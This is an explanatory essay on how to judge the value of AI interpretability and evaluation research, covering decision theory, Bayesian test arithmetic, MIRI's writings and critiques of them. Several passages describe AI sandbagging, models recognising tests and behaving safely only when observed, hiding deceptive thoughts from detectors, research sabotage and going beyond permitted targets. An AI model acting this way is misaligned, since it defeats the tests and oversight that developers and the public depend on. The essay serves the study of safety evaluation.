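# Insufficient versus worthless as judgments of AI interpretability and evaluation research

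## What it means to call a safety method insufficient, worthless or harmful

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that consist mostly of billions of numbers. Engineers don't design the finished program directly. They design a training process that automatically adjusts the numbers until the program performs well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the abilities their systems acquire. A company can therefore finish a model without knowing everything it can do.

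Interpretability researchers examine an AI model's internal numbers to try to work out what it is computing. In one common approach, they break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They hope eventually to monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning and to predict how it will act in untested situations.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack or weapons work. In an interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR founder Beth Barnes explained how her testing organisation builds one. The group starts with a scenario in which something very bad might happen, such as a model obtaining computing power and running copies of itself. It identifies the activities involved and turns them into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. Testers then try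 to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, because a model can fail for trivial reasons such as text in the wrong format. Barnes recommends doing elicitation on one set of tasks and measuring on another, so that testers do not mistake their own hints for the model's skill. Most such evaluations are behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs and actions, not its internals.

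*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked specialists which research directions excited them most, and the leading answers were interpretability, behavioural tests and work on governance. The harshest critics of interpretability and behavioural tests are pessimists, meaning people who expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Many of them have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until someone works out how to align such systems with human values.

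Pessimists deny that either method can certify a superhuman system, meaning provide strong enough evidence of its safety to rely on it where failure would be catastrophic. This is a very high standard. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation.

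### Four judgments and the premises they need

A method is insufficient if it cannot certify safety, alone or with the other methods now available. Someone can think this of today's methods without being a pessimist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes current risk management techniques as "improving but insufficient". Sharkey and colleagues, many of them professional interpretability researchers, concede that their field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals.

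Problems arise when people treat "insufficient" as if it meant one of three other things. A worthless method leaves knowledge, decisions and the chance of a good outcome no better than they would be without it. A milder criticism is that a method adds too little to those already in use, compared with what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. A harmful method makes the outcome worse on balance, for example through false assurance. Medicine keeps these judgments fairly separate. No scan can certify that a patient is free of cancer, but doctors who oppose a screening programme also cite figures on needless operations, or on what the money would do in another clinic.

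A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 helps to locate the missing premises. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out for a person who can either act now or first run a cost-free experiment. Let *a* range over the available acts, *k* over the possible states of the world and *e* over the possible results. Then:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₖ P(k, e) U(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₖ P(k, e) U(a, k)

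The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. Someone who waits can pick the best act for each result instead of one act for all of them, so free information never lowers expected value. It adds nothing only if the same act would be best whatever the result, or if the person already knows the result.

A critic who calls an insufficient method worthless has to argue that no result it could realistically produce would change what anyone does, now or later. This does not follow from the method's inability to certify that a model is safe to release, because the method may still reveal a problem that leads developers to stop and fix it.

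The claim that a method has low marginal value requires a comparison with the alternatives. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that "free" in Good's theorem excludes every cost, including time and lost opportunity. Research is never free in that sense, because the people who do it could be doing something else. The critic must therefore name an alternative and argue that it would achieve more. Because the result depends on what else is available, a fairly good method can fail this comparison and a poor one can win it.

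To show that a method is harmful, a critic has to show that one of the theorem's remaining assumptions fails, or that the method's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. One assumption is that the experiment doesn't change the facts. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Interpretability would fail in a similar way if its discoveries mainly helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Another assumption is that whoever gets the result draws the right conclusion from it. Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful observer can draw the wrong one if the observation is imprecise. In their example, someone glances at an unmarked clock and can read it only to within a minute. If the hand is at 53, the observer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance favours "even" when the correct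 answer is "odd". The glance favours the wrong answer at every other position of the hand too.

Good's theorem also concerns a single decision-maker, whereas a company may run a test and the public may hear only that the model passed. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls it "safety washing" when companies present gains in capability as gains in safety. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how people use results.

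The AI safety researcher Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* that work can be useful in expectation before anyone has a "complete story" of how it saves the world. He adds that some safety research is still too remote from any realistic use. A particular method may therefore be worthless, but this doesn't follow from its being insufficient.

### What an insufficient method can still do

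The simplest benefit is finding a real fault. One observed failure proves that the fault exists, and the developer can try to repair it or hold the model back, even if nobody can rule out other faults.

An evaluation can also set a lower bound, which is evidence that a model can do at least a certain amount. For example, a model that breaks into a test network can break into networks of that kind. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing at MIRI, conclude that security measures must at least guard against what a model has demonstrated. They deny that evaluations can set an upper bound, which would be evidence that a model can do no more than a certain amount, but they still call evaluations "valuable tools".

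Evidence well short of proof can change what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. They did not need proof that the models were dangerous or that the safeguards made them safe.

Finally, today's methods may build the knowledge that better ones need. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations contribute to the basic science of AI and to better elicitation. Barnes expects capability tests to become a foundation for later tests of whether a model is trying to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues observe that even an inability to understand highly advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand", presumably because it bears on whether to deploy such a system at all. One method used alone can provide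 all four benefits. It might also add to defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect test

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should move a belief. For a test that a model can pass or fail, it reads:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given". P(pass) counts all passes, from dangerous and safe models alike.

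In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. A test flags 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so it flags 140 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. The other 820 models pass, and 60 of them are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%. Of the 180 flagged models, 140 are dangerous, so a flag raises that chance to about 78%.

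Now suppose the test flags only 5% of dangerous models, the same rate as for safe ones. It flags 10 dangerous and 40 safe models, so 20% of the flagged models are dangerous. It passes 190 dangerous and 760 safe models, so 20% of the passed models are dangerous too. The result is worthless as evidence because it doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous.

Certification, by contrast, requires a very sensitive test. Suppose a model that passes must have less than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which is still an uncomfortable risk if the danger is extinction. Then fewer than one dangerous model can pass along with the 760 safe ones, so the test must flag about 99.6% of dangerous models.

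| Dangerous models the test flags | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 70% | 7% | 78% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 99.6% | 0.1% | 83% |

The test in the 30% row misses most dangerous models, so it cannot certify that a model is safe, and a pass barely changes the estimated chance of danger. But a flag triples that chance, because safe models rarely set the test off. The case for using a method may therefore rest entirely on the right-hand column, even though the argument that it cannot certify safety concerns the middle one.

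A test's value also depends on decisions, since a result can shift an estimate without changing what the developer does. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing a dangerous one is worth −10, and withholding is worth 0. Without a test, release has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so a sensible developer withholds. After a pass on the 70% test, the expected value is about 0.93 − 0.73 = +0.2, so the developer releases. If releasing a dangerous model is instead worth −1,000, the developer withholds whatever the test shows. The test then has no value for that decision, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

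This is probably the most respectable argument for going from "insufficient" to "worthless". If someone thinks the stakes are extinction and the prior chance of it is high, no available test could persuade them to proceed. But pessimists mostly do not make the release decisions. A more optimistic developer who puts the chance of danger at 2% and the loss at 10 would release without testing. If the same 70% test raises a flag, the chance of danger rises to about 22%, release has a negative expected value, and the developer holds back. So a test that is useless to the pessimist could still stop the optimist from making a serious mistake.

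### Where the real disputes lie

Most disputes about actual tests concern detection rates somewhere between 5% and 99.6%. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 bases its case on prior expectations, the results of an alignment assessment (tests of whether the model has harmful aims), and the claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. These correspond closely to the prior, the result and the detection rate in Bayes' rule. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about the assessment's "sensitivity", the statistical term for its detection rate. METR saw a risk that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

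The UK's AI Security Institute looked for sabotage of research in three Anthropic models and found none. It called this "encouraging initial evidence", but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. That description fits a passed test that somewhat lowers the estimated risk of sabotage. Apollo Research, an outside tester, came closer to calling its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 worthless. According to the testers' statement, reproduced in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work.

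A test's detection rate, then, depends on the model being tested. In 2024, Barnes was asked whether models were deliberately failing evaluations to look harmless. She thought it implausible because "They're not good enough." To do it unnoticed, they would have had to plan far better without writing down any reasoning than they could when they did write it down. She expected the worry to become more plausible with later models. CeSIA cites an experiment in which several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, deliberately did badly at arithmetic when they believed a high score would lead developers to remove their abilities. The experimenters had told the models about that consequence in the prompt, so the result shows that the models can underperform on purpose, but not that they habitually do.

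A superhuman system could recognise the test every time and behave as a safe model would. The test would then flag it only as often as it flags safe models, which is 5% of the time in the example. The test itself would be unchanged, but its results would match the top row of the table instead of the 70% row. Testers who did not notice would be worse off than if they had never run it. After a pass, they would take the chance of danger to be 7% when it was still 20%, and release a model they would otherwise have withheld. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model is set at 10, they would expect to gain 0.2, but their true expected result would be a loss of 1.2.

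Deception of this kind undermines some results more than others. If a superhuman system carries out a cyberattack in a test, the result is still a valid lower bound on its abilities. Interpretability might also remain somewhat useful where behavioural tests fail, because a system would have to disguise its internal computation as well as its behaviour. Experiments would have to show whether present methods could detect such a disguise. A critic thinking of superhuman systems and a researcher thinking of this year's models can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same method and both be right.

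## Yudkowsky and Soares on interpretability, 2021 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, his colleague there, are both pessimists who argued several times between 2021 and 2025 that interpretability would not prevent a catastrophe. They also said that a big philanthropic foundation should spend a billion dollars on it. It is less clear whether they ever called it worthless, because Yudkowsky aimed his harshest remarks at AI safety research in general and expressed his main verdict on interpretability's value with a phrase he had defined elsewhere, "dying with more dignity".

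### The 2021 chat

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from invited participants, most of them anonymous. When one asked how he felt about the AI safety community, he answered, "Very grim." He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless at the superintelligent level. He also thought the community's papers didn't teach him anything he couldn't have said before they were written.

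This is very close to calling the work worthless in the sense of Good's theorem, since Yudkowsky claimed that he already knew the results and that they would make no difference. But he was describing what he himself had learned from the papers, and a more optimistic company might still have learned something.

Yudkowsky then named some exceptions, including Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, which Yudkowsky often calls transparency. He predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". When a dangerous system arrived, researchers would be able to show an interesting pattern in layer 47 of the network, but they would need to know whether the system was plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky still considered Olah "exceptional in the field" because he was at least on a path towards something important.

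"Too little, too late" means insufficient, because Yudkowsky expected dangerous systems to arrive before the tools that could interpret them. "Exceptional" is a favourable judgment of marginal value, since it compares Olah's work with other safety researchers' work. Yudkowsky spoke similarly of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, saying that Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong but that with another ten of him "something might go right". He evidently thought research could be worth doing even if it wasn't on course to succeed.

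One participant objected that Yudkowsky was undervaluing small problems, because people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he probably valued decades of such work as much as the participant did. He suspected they disagreed about how soon AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) would arrive and how hard it would be to align. He expected people to face a system they couldn't read while "standing on top of a whole bunch of papers" about small problems. A given paper could still be worthless in the time available, but that judgment depends on a forecast, so someone who expects AGI later can accept everything Yudkowsky said about the method and still want to fund it.

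### Items 25 to 33 of *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe, which MIRI republished in 2025. In it, he wrote that he would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, rather than demand proof of safety. He also thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argued that nobody would find the right methods in time for the first attempt at which failure would be fatal. So when Yudkowsky calls a method insufficient, he is judging it against a much lower standard than the reliability of aviation.

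He placed nine of the reasons under a heading about transparency and interpretability, although several of them concern something else.

| Item | Yudkowsky's claim | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nobody knows what is going on inside a large network, and graphs of its attention don't show whether it is planning to kill us | Interpretability was insufficient in 2022 |
| 26 | Catching a bad plan in a weak system doesn't let anyone build a strong system without one | Interpretability is insufficient, and possibly worthless |
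| 27 | Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes those thoughts harder to detect | One use of interpretability can do harm |
| 28–30 | People can't check every option a smarter system considers or foresee what its outputs will lead to | Human review of outputs is insufficient |
| 31 | A system that understands its situation can choose its behaviour to deceive its testers | Behavioural tests are insufficient |
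| 32 | Words expose only the surface of human thought, so imitating them probably can't produce a powerful system | Nothing about interpretability; the claim concerns training |
| 33 | The system's concepts are very likely too alien to translate | Interpretability may stay insufficient even after researchers decode the numbers |

Some of these claims are now dated. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, lc, a writer on the forum LessWrong, observes that researchers now have "a little bit more idea" of what happens inside the networks, and leaves open whether they will ever understand enough. lc also disputes the claims about human review, saying that current models are much better than lc at security research, but that lc could follow nearly everything they do if they explained it. The reply shows that people can sometimes understand the work of a more capable system. It is weaker evidence about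 a system that is trying to mislead its reviewer, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

A commenter on lc's post recalled a prediction market that Yudkowsky set up in September 2022. The question was whether, by the end of 2026, anyone would have transparency into a useful pattern inside a language model, where the pattern's meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. By the commenter's account, Yudkowsky bought the probability down to 25%. That forecast is pessimistic, but someone certain that the field would learn nothing new would have pushed it much lower.

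### Catching a bad plan without being able to prevent one

Item 26 is the only one in which Yudkowsky asks what good interpretability would do if it worked. He supposes that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can read a system while it is still too weak to kill anyone, learns that it is planning to do so, and refuses to run it. Yudkowsky concludes that the discovery "would just result in us dying with more dignity", since knowing about the plan doesn't tell DeepMind how to build a stronger system that has no such plan, and two years later Facebook AI Research builds a system that destroys the world.

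In this story the discovery changes a decision, because DeepMind holds back, but the argument is that the outcome stays the same. That is true only if the discovery doesn't help anyone repair the system or influence other developers, and nobody can use the extra two years.

Yudkowsky is right that finding a fault is different from fixing it. He and Soares returned to the point in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an entry in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that AI models often make up answers and that no engineer can directly remove the part responsible. They expect deception to be even harder to remove, because a mature AI whose preferences differed from its operators' would get more of what it wanted by subverting them. An AI good at spotting advantages would keep rediscovering this one. If engineers trained the AI until they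 no longer detected deceptive thoughts, they might teach it to hide those thoughts better.

But finding a fault sometimes leads to fixing it, and Yudkowsky has applauded an example. In another entry, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, he describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. Its researchers recorded which sentences most strongly activated each position in a small language model, and trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the small model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it answered 9.11. Some of the most active positions were linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly.

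He added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. A stray association with Bible verses is also much easier to remove than a motive the system has good reason to keep. So the Transluce case shows that reading a network can help people change it, but not that anyone could remove a plan to kill people.

A detector can also help with repair if nobody trains against it. Developers could build several systems in different ways, run the detector on each, and keep the method that produces the fewest detected bad plans. This would still favour methods whose bad plans escape the detector, but choosing once among a few systems does so far less strongly than adjusting one system millions of times. lc accepts item 27 and adds that the heads of the leading laboratories seem to understand the problem, and that they use interpretability in at least a slightly smarter way.

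Yudkowsky's change of strategy has weakened the assumption that another developer would go ahead. In item 4 of *AGI Ruin* he argued that restraint by every powerful developer would only delay the end unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. By 2025 he and Soares were calling on humanity to "back off from the challenge". If every developer had to stop, no rival would be left to build the dangerous system, as item 26 assumes one would. An AI's documented plan to kill everyone would also be about the best evidence campaigners for a halt could have. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would stop when an alarm went off, but that doubt is about how companies behave, not what interpretability can find.

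Yudkowsky had already said that a delay like those two years was worth something. In his preface to the 2021 chat he wrote that it is better for the world to end a year later than immediately, and added, "Maybe the horse will sing." The line alludes to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year. But when someone in the chat suggested slowing research by stirring up public fear, Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". Delay helps only if somebody can use it, and in 2022 he saw hardly anyone who could.

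Item 26 is therefore a good argument that detection is not enough. Concluding from it that detection is worthless would require being sure of all three assumptions, and Yudkowsky's own writing gives reasons to doubt each of them.

### What "more dignity" measures

Yudkowsky had explained the phrase two months earlier, in a post for April Fool's Day 2022. Since survival looked unattainable, he wrote, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The title was a joke, but he gave dignity a unit of measurement, which was humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, its dignity in bits is:

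D = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose a research project raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The odds almost exactly double, from 1:999 to 1:499, so D rises from about −9.96 to −8.96, a gain of one bit. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% also doubles the odds, so it is also a gain of one bit. Ten one-bit gains would raise humanity's chance from 0.1% to slightly above 50%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough such contributions could in principle add up to survival, but he warned readers not to count on it.

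Yudkowsky described one imaginary project as doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". This makes sense only if both zeros are rounded, since doubling a true zero changes nothing and its logarithm isn't finite. By definition, whatever adds dignity makes survival more likely. If Yudkowsky meant dignity in this sense two months later, he granted in item 26 that interpretability has some value.

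The April post supports that reading, because Yudkowsky applied the idea to Olah by name. He wrote that if Olah had never existed, it would be much more likely that nobody would even try to read an AI system's intentions from its internal numbers, which he considered a less dignified way to die. He added that humanity would gain still more dignity if more transparency research produced a stronger warning. In the 2021 chat he had also explained that dignity could be useful, because people who were handling the expected disaster well would be better placed to take advantage of a "miracle", meaning some favourable way in which his picture of the problem turned out to be wrong.

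There is also a case for the harsher reading. In item 26 Yudkowsky wrote that detection would "just" bring more dignity, without defining "dignity" there. The April post also uses the word in its everyday sense, saying that a heroic but ignored warning would look better on humanity's tombstone. He warned that all this dignity might not raise the chance of survival much above 0%. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, understood the underlying advice as maximising the log odds of survival, but found the slogan "demotivating and depressing". A reader who first met the phrase in *AGI Ruin* could easily take it to mean that interpretability offers only a nobler death.

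Log odds can also obscure how much the starting point matters. With about eight billion people alive, a one-bit gain that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves about eight million lives in expectation, while one that raises it from 50% to 67% saves about 1.3 billion. Two people can agree that a project is worth one bit and still disagree strongly about whether it deserves their careers, because only one of them thinks humanity is nearly doomed.

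### Why they wanted a billion dollars for it

Soares gave a plainer verdict in a 2022 post on current research plans. His main concern was what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In an imagined exchange with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, he set three conditions for interpretability to solve this problem. The tools would have to keep working for fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design would have to happen to make it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding of the system to aim it.

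Soares was sceptical of all three, and elsewhere in the post he used a comparison with evolution to explain why tools might stop working. In the comparison, observers scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. This goes well for a long time, and they more or less decode the visual system. Then one primate invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools made for reading visual images are little help with its thoughts about topology. Soares used the comparison against a different proposal, a decoder trained alongside the AI, but it applies just as well to tools that researchers build by hand.

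This is an argument that interpretability is insufficient, and Soares did not claim that it was worthless. He wrote that better tools would leave humanity in a better position even if they met none of his conditions, and he expected them to serve as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan. He endorsed more work on interpretability "full-throatedly". He thought most newcomers to alignment were pursuing research that seemed doomed, but he named interpretability as an exception. His one misgiving about harm was that the work might make AI more capable long before it made AI safer, and in 2023 he warned about publishing interpretability results.

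In the same post, Rob Bensinger, who helped to write it, responded to a rival proposal by saying that the field's big bottleneck was "understandability / interpretability". Soares wrote that he liked the response. Calling interpretability the bottleneck suggests that work on it is not worthless.

Soares also explained why he could support research that he expected to fail. If people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated research programmes, each of which would solve much of the problem if it worked, he would start to think the odds were good. If each programme had, hypothetically, an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. He complained that hardly any such programmes existed. He thought most interpretability researchers were aiming at easier targets, though he said he would count an ambitious attempt to understand minds well enough to reshape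 them as a real effort on the central problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares made their most direct statements in the 2025 supplement. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they call themselves "fans of this field" and recall telling a major philanthropic foundation, about ten years earlier, to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. The foundation didn't, and they say they would give the same advice today. This was an argument from marginal value, since they thought outsiders could scale up interpretability more easily than MIRI's own competing research programme. Established scientists could move into it, and a grantmaker could tell good work from bad more easily.

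In the same entry, they guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems. If its total progress doubled every year, it would need nearly six years to close the gap from 1/50th and a little over twelve from 1/5,000th. They doubt that it can catch up at its current pace, because each new generation of models is much more complex than the last. They contrast this with IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. They write that interpretability has not reached a thousandth of that level of understanding, although they admit that they didn't calculate this figure.

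Yudkowsky and Soares had a practical reason to stress how little the field had achieved. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Interpretability researchers publicly rejected the claim, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated it to the US Senate, later acknowledged under questioning that it was untrue. While lawmakers were hearing such claims, even people who wanted more funding for interpretability research had reason to keep calling it insufficient.

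Yudkowsky and Soares state the judgment most briefly in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*: "It's helpful, but it's not a solution." Here "it" means reading an AI's thoughts, which nobody can yet do reliably. The sentence is therefore about how much interpretability would help if it succeeded, and it contradicts the bleakest reading of item 26, in which even success makes no difference. The evidence that they support today's much weaker methods is the funding advice and Yudkowsky's applause for Transluce.

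### Which field the harsh remarks cover

Asked about the safety community as a whole in the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said things that sound like "worthless". After discussing Christiano, Olah and a few others, he said that the rest was "a vast desert" of work that seemed to him mostly fake, pointless or predictable. He exempted Olah from this judgment but didn't say whether it applied to other interpretability researchers. He added that more money would not obviously help, because it would just produce more low-quality work.

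Yudkowsky was harsher in Section C of *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and would not recognise it if it happened. He said its members mostly chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. He wrote that a billion dollars would "produce mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere". On this view, the resulting work would be harmful, not just worthless, because it would obscure useful work.

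Yudkowsky and Soares recommended spending a billion dollars on interpretability, though Yudkowsky also predicted that a billion dollars for AI safety would be mostly wasted. These positions are compatible if the value of funding depends on whether funders can recognise good work. Yudkowsky thought the safety field in general lacked that ability, but he and Soares favoured interpretability partly because they thought a grantmaker could judge it.

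Some tension remains, because interpretability is part of AI safety and Yudkowsky made no exception for it in the passage about noise. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of their advice to the foundation also dates from 2025, about ten years after they gave it. But Soares's 2022 post shows that there was support for interpretability at MIRI within weeks of *AGI Ruin*, so the supplement was not a late attempt to sound reasonable. Yudkowsky called most AI safety research close to worthless and some of it harmful, but he said interpretability was late and far from enough, and he wanted more of it.

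### How readers heard it

A week after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accused Yudkowsky of blurring this distinction. Christiano agreed that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties and won't significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. But he thought Yudkowsky tended to conclude that studying a method would be little help when he saw that it wouldn't fix a problem straight away.

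Christiano explained the error in terms of logical quantifiers. To show that a research programme will fail, one has to show that *every* way of carrying it out will fail, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Christiano said Yudkowsky often showed only that *some* way would fail, and gave the use of interpretability tools in training (item 27) as an example. He also called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. He agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were too optimistic about it, and said he might have sympathised if Yudkowsky had been only moderately confident.

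The criticism fits item 27 well, because a warning against training on a detector is not an argument against using it in other ways. It fits item 26 less well, because Yudkowsky assumes there that interpretability has succeeded and asks what follows, so he isn't relying on a clumsy version of the research. Item 26 is weak because of its assumptions about repair, rivals and time.

Christiano also charged that Yudkowsky confuses having to get alignment right on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything from experiments beforehand. Yudkowsky concedes in item 3 of *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but he spends only half a sentence on this before his main point, and a reader could easily miss it.

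Other readers had similar trouble. Before reading Christiano's post, one commenter on it had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, including that Yudkowsky "badly equivocates" between saying that an approach doesn't obviously solve alignment and saying that it is doomed. Four years later, lc went through the essay and marked item 26 as correct but added "(but it can certainly help!)", as if Yudkowsky had denied it.

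The commenter who came closest to calling this research worthless sided with Yudkowsky. lc had asked whether measures such as interpretability probes and deliberate attacks on a model could raise the level of system that people can safely train. The commenter answered that they could, but that this didn't meet Yudkowsky's objection, and compared them to a wall around a house, which delays a clever thief who still wants the money but who eventually climbs it. The commenter wrote that such research is "still valuable" for someone who believes alignment is easy enough for a slight edge to win, but added that Yudkowsky doesn't appear to believe this and that the commenter doesn't either.

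The commenter's argument implies that the research has no value given Yudkowsky's view, which is more than he or Soares had claimed. The commenter is right that a small advantage is worth much less to someone who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% than to someone who puts it at 50%. But it is still worth something, and the advice to spend a billion dollars on interpretability came from people who thought the chance of survival was very low.

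## The MIRI paper on what dangerous-capability evaluations can and cannot show

In a 2024 paper, MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart say that developers should keep running dangerous-capability evaluations but shouldn't rely on them as the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. Their MIRI colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares reached much the same verdict on interpretability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities and could, with far more effort, assess the risk that people will misuse it. They say evaluations cannot set upper bounds, reliably forecast future models' abilities, or robustly assess the risk from a system that acts on its own.

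Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental, meaning that more thorough testing won't remove them. Their claim applies to the "current paradigm", in which testers measure a model's abilities by observing its behaviour. This leaves open the possibility that interpretability could one day supply what behavioural tests can't, although they say nobody has even a theoretical approach to measuring what a system is disposed to do.

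### Why a success proves more than a failure

One successful attack sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities. To set an upper bound, testers would have to rule out every better method, including those nobody has invented, and they have no principled way to tell when they have elicited the model's full capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test of whether models can find and exploit security holes. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. About two months later, researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% figure was correct as a lower bound on the model's ability, but as an upper bound it was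 too low by a factor of 14 even for single attempts.

A model can also learn a missing skill from material it reads while working. If it can do most but not all steps of an attack, testers can't easily predict whether it would learn the rest this way.

Lower bounds may not hold outside the test that produced them. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set on cybersecurity, testers can expect about 60% on further questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a question set. A developer therefore has to guard against more than the model has demonstrated, without knowing how much more.

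If a skilled team tries hard to elicit an ability and fails, it should think the ability somewhat less likely. Barnett and Thiergart say only that such a failure isn't strong evidence on its own. They also mention that on other benchmarks the same model tends to improve steadily as people find better ways to use it, without a jump like Naptime's. A developer could allow for steady improvement by stopping well short of the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart recommend this and call it setting "conservative red lines", though they can't say how conservative the lines need to be.

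### The rule of three

Even testers with perfect methods face a statistical limit. Suppose they run *n* independent trials, and the model never does the thing they fear. If its true rate of doing it is *p*, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

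Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. That is a modest assurance for a widely used product, because a model could misbehave in nearly 10,000 of a million jobs and still be within the bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

A clean record can be much better at showing that one model differs from another than at showing how low a model's true failure rate is. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and Astra did so 0% of the time. If OpenAI had run only ten trials, Astra's true rate could still be as high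 as 26%. But a model as bad as Sol would pass all ten only about once in 700 attempts, so even ten trials would be good evidence that Astra behaves better on this test.

The rule of three also depends on three assumptions about how the trials relate to the world outside the laboratory.

The trials have to resemble real use. Suppose all 300 are short jobs, but a tenth of real jobs are long, and the model misbehaves in half of those. Its overall rate is then at least 5%, five times the supposed limit. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. The old tests had given incomplete assurance, but the company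 could improve them once it knew what they lacked.

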